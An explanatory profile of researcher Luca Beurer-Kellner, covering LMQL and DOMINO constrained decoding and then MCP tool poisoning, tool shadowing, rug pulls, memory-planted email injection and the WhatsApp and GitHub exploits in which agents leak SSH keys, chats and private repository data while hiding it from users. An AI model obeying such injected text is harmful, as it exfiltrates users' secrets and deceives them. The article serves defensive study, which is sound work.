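# Luca Beurer-Kellner on the security of AI agents and MCP tool poisoning

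## Who is Luca Beurer-Kellner, and what did he work on before agent security?

Luca Beurer-Kellner is a computer scientist who works on the security of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by choosing and calling tools in several steps. An agent might search a mailbox, read a file, then send a message. As a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, he created LMQL, a programming language for controlling what language models write. In April and May 2025, he and his colleagues at Invariant Labs, a Swiss start-up, showed that attackers could hijack agents with text hidden in tool descriptions, messages and GitHub issues. He now works at Snyk, the security company that bought Invariant in June 2025. He has done nearly all his research with co-authors.

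### Career

Beurer-Kellner did his doctorate in the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), the group of ETH computer science professor Martin Vechev. The publication list on his website begins in 2022, with one paper on configuring computer networks with machine learning and another on learned bug detectors. In 2023, programming with language models became his main topic. For 2024 he lists three papers on steering text generation and two on the security of agents, including AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents. Every paper he lists from 2025 and 2026 is about security.

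Invariant Labs came out of ETH in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). The company made tools for monitoring and restricting agents. It listed Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer, and its chief executive was Marc Fischer, a fellow doctoral student who had worked with him on LMQL. When Fischer announced the company's official status as an ETH spin-off, he wrote that it built on the founding team's university research into securing and controlling AI systems.

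Snyk, which sells software for finding security flaws in code, announced its purchase of Invariant Labs on 24 June 2025 and did not disclose the price. Snyk (2025) named four people as leading Invariant: Fischer, Beurer-Kellner, Vechev and Florian Tramèr, another ETH professor. Vechev may have had a smaller role, since one version of the company's team page listed him as an advisor.

Sources from 2026 place him at Snyk, although his website, which lists papers from that year, still gives Invariant as his employer. Snyk described him as a "Staff Senior Engineer" in February 2026. That month he and his colleague Hemang Sarkar scanned all 3,984 agent skills on the marketplace ClawHub (a skill is a downloadable package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a task). They found 283 that instructed agents to handle passwords, keys or card numbers in ways that could expose them, according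 to Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026). *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a security workshop in The Hague in November 2026, is the most recent evidence of his position and gives his affiliation as Snyk, Switzerland.

### LMQL: a prompt as a program

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding method then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding, or argmax, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and beam search extends several promising texts in parallel.

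None of this guarantees output that another program can read. In 2022, developers who wanted a one-word answer typically asked for it in the prompt, cut off any extra text and tried again if the result was unusable. In *Prompting Is Programming*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022) proposed writing the prompt and the rules for the answer as one program. They presented the work in 2023 at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages.

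A small query in their language might look like this:

```
argmax
    "Review: {REVIEW}\n"
    "The tone of this review is [LABEL]"
from "gpt2-xl"
where LABEL in ["positive", "negative", "neutral"]
```

The first line sets the decoding method, and the quoted lines are the prompt. Curly braces insert a value the program already has, and square brackets mark a gap, called a hole, for the model to fill. The `from` line names the model, and the `where` line states the constraint. Ordinary Python can go between the prompt lines, so a loop or branch can depend on what the model has just written. An optional final instruction returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of a single choice, which suits classification tasks.

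LMQL enforces the constraint while the model is writing. Before each new token the runtime builds a mask m, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 if the token could still lead to a permitted answer, 0 if it could not. It multiplies each probability p by the matching entry and rescales what remains so that it adds up to one:

p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σₛ m(s) · p(s)

Suppose the unconstrained model gives "great" a probability of 0.50, "positive" 0.20, the fragment "ne" 0.10 and "negative" 0.05, with the other 0.15 spread over tokens that begin none of the three labels. The mask removes those tokens and "great", which was the most likely token. The remaining probabilities total 0.35, so rescaling gives "positive" 0.57, "ne" 0.29 and "negative" 0.14. Greedy decoding selects "positive". If the query used sampling and drew "ne", the runtime would compute a new mask that allowed only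 continuations towards "negative" or "neutral", such as "gative" or "utral". The answer is always one of the three labels, but it can still be the wrong one.

Fixed lists are easier to enforce than a rule such as "fewer than 20 words", which the runtime has to check while the sentence is still incomplete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore label each part of a constraint by whether its value is final, can vary freely, can only rise or can only fall as the text grows. A word count can only rise, so once a text reaches the limit, no continuation can satisfy the rule and the runtime can stop generating. The follow map computes how each candidate token would affect the constraint and masks only those that would make a violation certain.

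The LMQL paper proves that the mask never removes a usable token. If T is the set of tokens from which some valid completion exists, and M is the set the mask lets through, then T ⊆ M. M may be larger than T because some tokens lead to dead ends that the follow map cannot detect in advance. When that happens, LMQL has to back up and try another path.

To test the language, they compared it with a Python program that called a standard text-generation function, received the output in chunks and did its own parsing. Two tasks, finding the odd word in a list and working out dates, used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the third task, the model answered questions using Wikipedia, and in the fourth, it used a calculator for arithmetic. The results below are for the open model GPT-J on the first two tasks. "Billable tokens" are the tokens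 a commercial provider would charge for.

| Task | Accuracy, baseline → LMQL | Model runs | Billable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 33.3% → 34.5% | 73 → 42 | 1,179 → 861 (−27%) |
| Dates | 22.9% → 22.9% | 103 → 57 | 4,131 → 2,845 (−31%) |
| Questions with Wikipedia | not reported | 150 → 95 | 3,404 → 807 (−76%) |
| Arithmetic with calculator | not reported | 210 → 71 | 3,649 → 550 (−85%) |

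The savings in the last two rows are large because the baseline had to start a new request and pay for the whole prompt again each time it paused to use a tool, whereas LMQL did everything in a single request. The LMQL programs were also shorter, at 9 to 22 lines compared with 34 to 78.

These results are from 2023 and depend on their setting. The 27–31% savings are averages over many questions. The 85% comes from one arithmetic problem, which GPT-J got wrong under LMQL too. The baseline was a deliberately simple interface, and Beurer-Kellner and his coauthors acknowledge that they ran no study with real users. LMQL also needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step. OpenAI's API did not provide that at the time, so they could test GPT-3.5 only in a limited way.

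In the ETH Board's article *A new form of human-computer interaction*, published before the conference, Beurer-Kellner presented constraints as a way to steer a model away from unwanted output. He cautioned that "full guaranteed prevention of bad behaviour is still very hard to achieve".

### DOMINO: constraints that leave the answer intact

Masking has a side effect that does not appear in the labels example. The rules of a format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data, refer to symbols such as an opening brace, a quotation mark, a colon or blank space. A model's tokens come from statistics over ordinary text, so their boundaries may not match those symbols. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) studied the effects of this mismatch in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*.

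After a model writes the opening brace of a JSON object and a line break, its most probable next token may combine a space and a quotation mark. The JSON grammar treats these as two symbols, blank space and the start of a string. Beurer-Kellner and his co-authors call a token that crosses such a boundary a bridge token. A naive checker tests only whether a token fits the one symbol that may come next, so it masks the combined token. The model then has to write the blank space and the quotation mark separately, perhaps using a tab instead of a space. The result is still valid JSON, but the model is now continuing from text it would hardly ever have produced by itself, which can change the object's contents as well as its spacing.

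They measured the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Mistral 7B writing its reasoning and answer in JSON. The model got 41.5% right without constraints and 30.8% with naive masking. They wanted a "minimally invasive" method, which they define as one that lets the constrained model produce any valid output the unconstrained model could produce for the same prompt.

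Checking for bridge tokens is not hard in principle, and some earlier systems did it. The trouble is cost, because in the worst case the software must test every token in the vocabulary against the grammar at every step. DOMINO, the algorithm in the paper, moves most of that work to before the model starts:

1. It builds a scanner, a small state machine that reads characters and tracks which symbol of the grammar it is in, and how far through.
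2. For every state of the scanner and every token in the vocabulary, it records which symbols or parts of symbols the token would pass through. The space-and-quote token passes through two.
3. It stores these sequences in a tree for each state, so that tokens with the same opening symbols share a branch.
4. During generation, a parser walks the tree for the current state and cuts off branches that the grammar forbids at that point. The tokens on the surviving branches form the mask.

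Accuracy depends heavily on how deep the parser walks the tree. Stopping after the first symbol is enough for valid output, but it loses the bridge tokens and gives the 30.8% above. Looking one symbol further lowered accuracy to 10%, apparently because it pushed the model into irregular spacing. Only a full walk of the tree satisfied the paper's definition, and accuracy returned to 41.8%.

DOMINO also makes use of the predictability of formatted text. In a JSON object with fixed field names, the model will almost always write the same few tokens after a given field. DOMINO counts which tokens the model produced in each state of the scanner and parser, and uses those counts to guess up to ten tokens ahead. It can then check the whole guess in a single run of the model and keep only the part that matches the model's own output. This is a form of speculative decoding, which normally needs a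 second, smaller language model to make the guesses. Where text is less predictable, DOMINO can check only the token the model proposes, and compute a full mask only if that token breaks the rules.

The comparison used Mistral 7B on GSM8K and covered two existing tools: Guidance, a library in which developers write output templates, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally.

| Method | Correct answers | Speed relative to no constraint |
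|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5% | 1.00× |
| Guidance, fixed template | 34.5% | 0.98× |
| Guidance, flexible spacing | 40.3% | 0.54× |
| llama.cpp grammar | 37.5% | 0.80× |
| DOMINO, full lookahead | 41.8% | 1.77× |

With 400 test questions, the difference between 41.5% and 41.8% is about one question. This is good evidence that DOMINO didn't reduce accuracy, but not that it improved it. On a second task, picking out names in text, Mistral scored 21% both without constraints and with DOMINO, compared with 9.8% with the fixed Guidance template.

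The speed gains depended on the format. XML with a fixed schema ran up to 1.84 times as fast as unconstrained text. JSON without a schema ran at about the same speed as unconstrained text (0.96× on Mistral), and C code ran slower, at 0.78×, because C is hard to predict from simple counts. These figures exclude preparation time, which was one to five seconds for most grammars and about twenty for C. DOMINO therefore suits applications that use the same format many times, and the tests covered only grammars known in advance.

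As of 2026, constrained decoding is routine. Commercial model providers offer output that fits a developer's JSON schema, as OpenAI has since August 2024, and the common open-source programs for running models support it too. The speeds above only show how the tools available in early 2024 compared.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The Wikipedia task in the LMQL paper already used a small agent. The model alternated between lines of reasoning and lines of action, and a constraint limited its actions to Search and Finish. After a Search, Python code looked up the subject the model had named and added the result to the prompt, and the model continued from there.

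Current agents work on the same loop with more tools. For their experiments, Das and colleagues built an email assistant that could read and search an inbox and send, reply to and forward messages. To use one of these tools, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in its arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. Ordinary software, rather than the model, accesses the mailbox to carry out the call and returns the result as more text for the model to read.

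The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives applications and tools a common way to connect. An MCP server offers tools. One server might give access to a company's files, and another to a messaging service. An MCP client is an application, such as the code editor Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Desktop, that lets a model use these tools. When the two connect, the server sends the client a list of its tools, with each tool's name, plain-language description and argument format. The client passes this list to the model. If the model calls a tool, the client forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model. The model therefore receives text from the server before any call, in the tool descriptions, and after a call, in the results.

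This matters because a language model receives the user's request, a tool's description and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and no mechanism reliably keeps it from treating a sentence in the email as an instruction. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is "indirect" when the attacker places the text in something the agent will fetch instead of sending it to the agent directly.

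Das and colleagues describe an attack that needs only a single email. The email contains hidden instructions, which the assistant saves to its long-term memory while going through the inbox. When the user later mentions, say, their income while asking about a tax return, the assistant emails what they wrote to the attacker. With no defences on the memory, and a hundred harmless sessions between the planting and the trigger, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of trials against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and up to 100% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are for a strong attacker who knew the assistant's instructions and tools and used an automated search to improve the emails. But the models date from 2025 and 2026, and their makers had trained them to resist such manipulation.

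Constrained decoding would not have prevented this. It can ensure that every call names a real tool and contains a properly formed address, but a call that sends the user's income to the attacker meets both conditions. A developer could also limit the recipient to a list of known contacts, using the same kind of mask as in the labels example. That would block this email, but the developer would have to decide who may receive mail, because that can't be derived from a grammar.

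## How can a tool's description hijack an AI agent?

Most users never read the tool descriptions that a client passes to the model. In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer showed that whoever writes a tool's description can use it to take over the agent. They named the attack tool poisoning. It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the attacker's text is in the tool's description.

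MCP makes this easy because a tool's description is free text, and the protocol doesn't limit its length or content. For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven popular frameworks for building agents and found that all of them pass the description to the model without checking it.

### Two experiments in Cursor

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer built an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor. The tool also accepted a free-text note as a third argument. In the description, they wrote that the tool would fail unless the agent first read two files and passed their contents as the note. One was Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for the user's other servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. They also asked the agent to talk about the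 mathematics of addition in the meantime and not to mention the files.

Cursor's agent complied, reading the files and sending their contents to the server as the note. Cursor asked the user to confirm the tool call, but the dialog showed only a simplified view, and even the expanded view left out the key.

The agent was using the description roughly as intended. Honest descriptions also contain commands. Shaikh and Montaruli found several among 125 harmless descriptions from public servers that legitimately direct the model to a different tool. A model that ignored every such instruction would use its tools badly.

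The wording of the attack matters too. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, the first systematic test of tool poisoning, concluded that an effective poisoned description needs a condition that triggers it, a harmful action and a plausible reason. In the addition tool, the condition was that the user wanted a sum, the action was reading the files, and the stated reason was that the tool would not work otherwise. Wang and colleagues also took attack texts that older tests had placed in tool results and put them in tool descriptions. Those texts contained only a harmful action, and almost none of them succeeded.

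For the second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered another addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false technical rule that every email had to go to a certain address, which belonged to the attacker, with the real recipient given in the body. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker. The log showed the changed recipient only in the arguments of the tool call.

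In tool shadowing, a description from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools. The client puts the descriptions from all connected servers into the same context. Nothing there limits a server's text to that server's own tools, so the model takes a rule about email into account even when it comes from a calculator's description. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, because the tool's description is already in the context.

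Even a user who reads every description before approving a server is not fully protected, because the server can change the descriptions afterwards. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to malicious updates of software packages. The attack works because the user approves a tool once, while the client keeps fetching the current description from the server. According to Beurer-Kellner, Claude and Cursor did not notify users of such changes in April 2025. Rug pulls are the easiest of these problems to fix. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out that clients could show the description at the start and alert the user whenever it changes.

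An attacker can combine these techniques by offering a server that looks harmless when the user approves it, and later giving it a description that redirects a trusted tool. The user then sees the agent using only trusted tools.

The security firm Trail of Bits reported the same weakness in *Jumping the line* in April 2025. The malicious description claimed that the user had an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was itself a command that opened the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. Claude Desktop was among the clients that followed the instruction, and it did so while using other tools.

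### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after the first disclosure, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer combined a rug pull with shadowing against a real service. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the agent was connected to a trusted server that could list the user's WhatsApp chats and send messages, and to the attacker's server, which offered a fact of the day.

The attack went as follows:

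1. The user installed the fact server and approved its tool, which at that point had an honest one-line description.
2. When the server started for the second time, it supplied a new description. This one contained a false rule that WhatsApp messages had to go through a "proxy" number, with the user's recent chats attached as proof of identity.
3. The user asked the agent to send someone a message.
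4. The agent sent it to the attacker's number instead, together with the chats.

The agent never called the fact tool. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the data left in an ordinary message from the user's own account. Running the malicious server in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the user's files, would not have helped either, since the server only had to supply text. Invariant Labs said the attacker could get the user's entire chat history, but only if it was already in the agent's context. In the attack text, the attacker asked for the result of an earlier request to list chats, and so received what that request had returned.

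On 9 April they added a version of the attack to the post that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to know the victim's number and send a WhatsApp message containing the injection. The agent read the message when it listed the chats. The next time the user sent a message, the agent redirected it and attached the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts.

| | Malicious server | Injected message |
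|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | A server that the user had installed and approved | The victim's phone number |
| Where the model read the attack | A tool description | The result of a tool call |
| What leaked | Chat history already in the context | Recent contacts' phone numbers |

The second version was somewhat harder to get working, because Beurer-Kellner and Fischer had to change the text from the first so that it looked as if the stranger's message had already ended. They compared this to early SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs it as part of a command.

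They suggested two possible reasons for the remaining difficulty but tested neither. Models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions because developers train them to rank instructions by source (the "instruction hierarchy"). Results may also be less prominent in the context than descriptions. The two versions also asked for different data, so the smaller leak does not show that a message can obtain only contacts.

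In these attacks too, Cursor asked the user to approve the message before sending it. But the dialog identified the recipient only by a phone number, and the message looked like a short greeting at first glance, so a user who did not inspect it closely had little reason to refuse. Trail of Bits questioned approval more broadly, because people often use an assistant for work they don't know well and are therefore poorly placed to spot a harmful detail in what it proposes. Some clients also let users turn off confirmation for commands.

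### Could a malicious server not simply read the files itself?

The strongest early objection came from a commenter in a Hacker News thread on *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an April 2025 article that drew on Invariant's findings. The commenter argued that these attacks cross no security boundary, because an MCP server on the user's computer already runs with the user's permissions. It can open an SSH key file itself, without tricking a model into reading it. The same complaint would apply to any package or editor extension from a stranger.

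For local servers this is largely right, and criminals do take the direct route. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (December 2026) described a finding by the security company Apiiro that two fake servers for checking cryptocurrency accounts installed malware as soon as the user's agent started them. The attack used no prompt injection, and the agent did not have to call a tool.

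Other commenters replied that many servers are remote. A remote server cannot open the user's files, but its description can lead the local agent to read them and send them over. A weather service would then get the user's SSH key, even though the user gave only the agent access to it. Data behind other servers is also at risk. A sandboxed local program cannot read the user's mail, but it may still be able to redirect what the agent sends through a trusted email tool.

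Beurer-Kellner conceded part of the point in the thread. He wrote that package managers should vet local servers and that remote ones "are actually harder to verify". But he thought isolating servers from one another would not address the problem, because their descriptions share one context. The attack using an injected WhatsApp message supports his view, since it involved no malicious server.

In one case, attackers used tool poisoning even though they already had code on the victim's machine. The malware SANDWORM_MODE, which the security company Socket analysed, spread through fake packages for developers. According to SC Media, it installed a rogue MCP server with prompt injections in the descriptions of its three tools. SecurityWeek reported that the malware's targets included Claude Code and Cursor, and that it sought secrets such as SSH keys and cloud credentials. The attackers may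 have used coding assistants because an assistant reading files looks less suspicious than an unknown program doing so.

### How often does it work?

In their Cursor and WhatsApp experiments, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer showed that each attack could succeed, but they did not report how many attempts it took or how often it failed.

Wang and colleagues published the first systematic figures in August 2025. They wrote 1,348 test cases around 45 real MCP servers and ran them on 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful instruction. The average success rate across the models, which are now old, was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases.

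Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in July 2026. They combined each with 12 set-ups, eleven agent frameworks and direct use of OpenAI's API, and with 45 attack scenarios. More than half of the scenarios used the tool description, while others placed the attack elsewhere, for instance in tool results. In each run the agent had an honest server, a malicious server, a harmless task and access to a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%, but the models differed enormously:

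| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall rate mostly measures how often agents obeyed, rather than how often a secret leaked. Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed that the secret reached their stand-in for the attacker in 255 runs, about 12% of the successes. That share understates the danger because half of the successes were calls to dummy tools that recorded the request and sent nothing on.

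The choice of framework made little difference. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, and the frameworks that did much better did so by accident. Pydantic AI, for example, blocked 14 of the scenarios because it rejects two tools with the same name. Resistance depended mostly on the model, and newer models were not always better. Anthropic's recent models did far better than its older ones, but 43.7% of attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3, compared with 21.6% against Mistral Large 2. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the prompt injection and then carried it out.

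The low rates for the best models may understate the risk. All the scenarios came from published techniques, so developers may have trained their models on similar attacks. Every model also faced the same texts, whereas a determined attacker would keep rewriting the text until it worked. Das and colleagues used an automated search to do this in their email attacks, which succeeded far more often, although those attacks targeted an assistant's memory rather than its tool descriptions.

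### Malicious servers in use

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in the wild stole emails through its code, without tool poisoning, so it did not have to fool a model. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email and worked properly for 15 versions. The next version, which the security news site The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that secretly copied every email to the developer. The security company Koi, which discovered it, counted about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, and from that estimated that 300 organisations were affected. The case resembles a rug pull in that the tool gained users' trust before it turned malicious.

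A closer match to the WhatsApp demonstration appeared in August 2026. In *Deadbugz*, Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security described a server that offered to format and summarise text. After an agent had made three tool calls, the server added instructions to its tool descriptions to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user, so a short inspection would have found nothing wrong. Fogel cited Invariant's sleeper server as the precedent.

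A single GitHub account tried to spread the server by proposing changes to 23 software projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of the proposals added it as a remote server, a case the local-server objection doesn't cover. When Pillar reviewed all 23 proposals, 19 were closed, four were still open and none had gone through GitHub's normal merge process. Deadbugz shows that someone tried the technique outside a laboratory, but not that it stole anything.

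### The 2026 audit of agent skills

Agent skills take the problem a step further, because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them. In February 2026 Beurer-Kellner and five co-authors at Snyk scanned the 3,984 skills in which he and Sarkar also found the unsafe handling of passwords. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, report three main figures, which measure different things:

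- **76 skills, or 1.9%, were confirmed as malicious.** The researchers checked flagged skills by hand and found malware installation, data theft and the like.
- **534 skills, or 13.4%, had at least one critical flag.** Their automated scanners had reported prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download.
- **1,467 skills, or 36.82%, had other security issues.** These included careless handling of passwords and reading web pages that an attacker could edit, which can be risky without being malicious.

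Snyk (2026) reported that 36.82% of skills had at least one security flaw of any kind and that 76 malicious payloads were confirmed. Its prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills, or roughly 100. Snyk's headline misstated these results, putting prompt injection at 36% and the number of malicious payloads at 1,467.

Snyk also reported that its critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace. The researchers found the malicious skills by checking what the scanners had flagged, so the catch rate reveals little about what the scanners miss. The lack of flags on the most-used skills shows that the scanners rarely raise false alarms on popular, well-kept skills, but not how many of the 534 critical flags on less-known skills were justified.

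All 76 confirmed cases triggered the detector for malicious code, and 91% also triggered the one for prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the two techniques reinforce each other, because the injected text prepares the agent to run code that a person would reject.

They also found a counterpart to the rug pull in skills. Some download further instructions each time they run, so their operator can change what the agent does without publishing a new version. One skill, from the website Moltbook, checked for updates every few hours and replaced its own instructions with whatever the site supplied. Anyone who controlled the site could have redirected every agent that used the skill, even if its users had read the original instructions carefully. The researchers did not accuse Moltbook of an attack.

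## How did a GitHub issue expose private data, and whose job is it to prevent that?

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. On a public repository, any GitHub user can file an issue, such as a bug report, and anyone can read the pull requests, which are proposed changes to the project. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner showed that an attacker could use issues and pull requests to get private data out of an agent, even though none of the agent's tools were poisoned.

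### The attack

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones, which held personal projects and details about the owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server and ran Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models. The attack went as follows:

1. As the attacker, they filed an issue on the game's repository. In it they asked for a section about the author in the README, the file that introduces a project, because the author deserved more recognition. The text directed the reader to go through the READMEs of all the author's repositories, include everything and list the author's other projects. It added that the author "does not care about privacy".
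2. As the owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude read the issue, followed its instructions and opened the private repositories.
4. Claude put what it had found into a pull request on the public repository.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The data leaked whether or not the owner accepted the pull request, because the pull request was public.

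By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited* objected that the attack works only if the user has turned this off. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had written that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but they gave no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* pointed to confirmation fatigue, where checking every call becomes a burden.

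Every component worked as designed. The server fetched issues and files the owner was entitled to see and opened a pull request the owner was entitled to open. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub alone could not solve the problem with a patch. They also wrote that any agent using the server was vulnerable, whatever the model. That goes further than their evidence, since they reported results for only one client and one model and gave no success rate.

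In his post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the case an example of the lethal trifecta, his name for giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He had worried that users would create this combination by connecting several servers, but GitHub's server provided all three by itself.

### Toxic flow analysis

In July 2025 Beurer-Kellner, Milanta and Fischer proposed toxic flow analysis, a way to find such combinations before an attacker does. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that together cause a security breach, though each call may be legitimate alone. Invariant Labs (2025) released an early version of the analysis in its scanner, MCP-scan.

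The scanner looks up which tools the agents on a user's machine can call and builds a graph of the possible sequences of calls. It labels each tool by how trustworthy the text it returns is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then searches the graph for dangerous sequences and scores them. The method can also use records of an agent's past actions.

In the GitHub case, the labels would look like this:

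| Tool call | Label |
|---|---|
| Read the issues on the public repository | Source of untrusted text |
| Read files in a private repository | Source of private data |
| Open a pull request on the public repository | Way out |

The first two calls can come in either order because both results stay in the agent's context. The sequence becomes dangerous when a call that can send data out follows them. One tool can also have several labels. For example, a tool that reads files can return private data from one repository and a stranger's text from another.

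Developers can't check every combination of tools by hand, because the agent decides which tools to combine while it is running. A set of *n* tools has 2ⁿ subsets, so ten tools have 1,024. The repository and pull request groups in GitHub's server contain 27 tools (GitHub, 2025), which makes more than 134 million subsets, without counting the different orders in which the agent could call them. Labeling each tool reduces the work. In a simplified version with three yes-or-no labels per tool, ten tools require 30 decisions, and software can then find every combination of an untrusted source, a private source and a way to send data out.

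The analysis can show that a dangerous path exists, but whether an attack would succeed depends on whether the model follows the injected text and whether the user approves the calls. The analysis can also miss a path if a tool is labeled incorrectly. For example, a web browsing tool may look like only a source of text, but an agent can use it to leak data by including the data in the address of a page it requests.

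Too many warnings are also a problem. An ordinary email assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to private ones and can send mail, so it has the lethal trifecta from the start. A warning about it would be correct, but the user would learn little about how likely an attack is. Beurer-Kellner and his co-authors published no figures on how many of the flagged sequences lead to working attacks. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks considered the technique promising but still at an early stage, and described its results as paths for further investigation.

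### Protocol, model or agent system?

Over two months, Beurer-Kellner located the underlying problem in different parts of the system. In Invariant Labs' April notice on tool poisoning, he and Fischer called MCP's trust in tool descriptions a "fundamental flaw" that "needs to be addressed at the protocol, server ...". Later that month he told The New Stack, a technology news site, that MCP "generally does not have a security issue per se" and that the problem was in the models. In May he and Milanta called the GitHub attack an architectural problem that had to be solved in the agent system.

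The underlying cause is that models may treat any text in their context as an instruction, which was true before MCP existed. The remedy depends on how the text gets in. Clients can show users a tool's description and refuse to accept changes to it, as Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommended in April. Neither step would have helped against the GitHub issue, because the tool descriptions were harmless. Preventing that attack required limiting what the agent could do after reading a stranger's text, and the agent system is the place to do it because it combines the tool calls.

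His comments in the Hacker News thread *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* explain why he did not simply leave the problem to model developers. Another commenter wanted models to strictly separate the user's instructions from outside text, which the models must not obey. Beurer-Kellner answered that this would work in an ideal setting but conflicts with what people expect of agents. An agent asked to install a software library has to follow the steps in the library's README, so it must treat some outside text as instructions. The commenter replied that the agent could treat those steps as information about how to reach the user's goal and ignore anything that doesn't serve it. That is a reasonable way for an agent to behave, but the model must still judge which steps serve the goal, and an attacker will try to influence that judgement.

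The wording of the April statements still conflicts, because a protocol with a fundamental flaw has a security issue. Beurer-Kellner's remark to The New Stack is better evidence of his personal view than the notice, which had two authors. Invariant also had a commercial interest, since it recommended its own products in both the April and May posts. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, but it is a reason to compare it with what others concluded.

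Anthropic compared MCP servers to third-party software packages, which leaves users to decide whose code they trust. The comparison suits malicious servers but does not help with the GitHub attack, because that server came from GitHub itself and a careful review would have found nothing wrong with it.

The German technology news site heise put more of the blame on the protocol. Its article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* criticised MCP for putting session identifiers in web addresses and giving poor guidance on authentication. Heise also thought the demonstration assumed some carelessness by the user. Better authentication is useful, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the agent was using the owner's account with the owner's permission.

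Commenters in the thread on the GitHub attack disagreed about what GitHub's server should do. One wrote that it should never allow an agent to mix public and private repositories. Another asked how the server could know that separate tool calls were connected. A third suggested that it could ask the user for confirmation before any change to a public repository. Such measures could have made this leak harder. But an agent may also read private data through GitHub's server and send it out through someone else's email tool, which GitHub doesn't control.

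### Would a narrower access token have been enough?

Software acting for a GitHub user needs an access token, a credential that determines what it may do. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that give access only to selected repositories. The commenter who began the thread pointed out that the attack fails if the token covers only the public repository, because the agent then cannot read the private ones. The flyingpenguin blog post *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* was harsher and accused Invariant of calling a badly configured token a "critical vulnerability" to sell a product.

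Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. But he said people want general agents that "do not have to be unlocked on a repository-by-repository basis", so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model. He proposed restricting what the agent can do with the token while it works.

Other commenters described why people choose broad access. One counted 20 to 30 permissions in GitHub's settings and could imagine users giving up and creating a token with access to everything. Another tried Google's coding agent Jules, which asked for access to all his repositories. He created a second GitHub account for it with access to only a few, but someone then told him he could also limit Jules to chosen repositories in GitHub's settings.

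The objection holds for the demonstration. A token limited to the Pac-Man repository would have prevented the leak without hindering the request, which concerned only that repository. The objection is weaker for work that needs both public and private repositories, such as fixing a public bug with the help of private code, because a token that permits this work also permits the leak.

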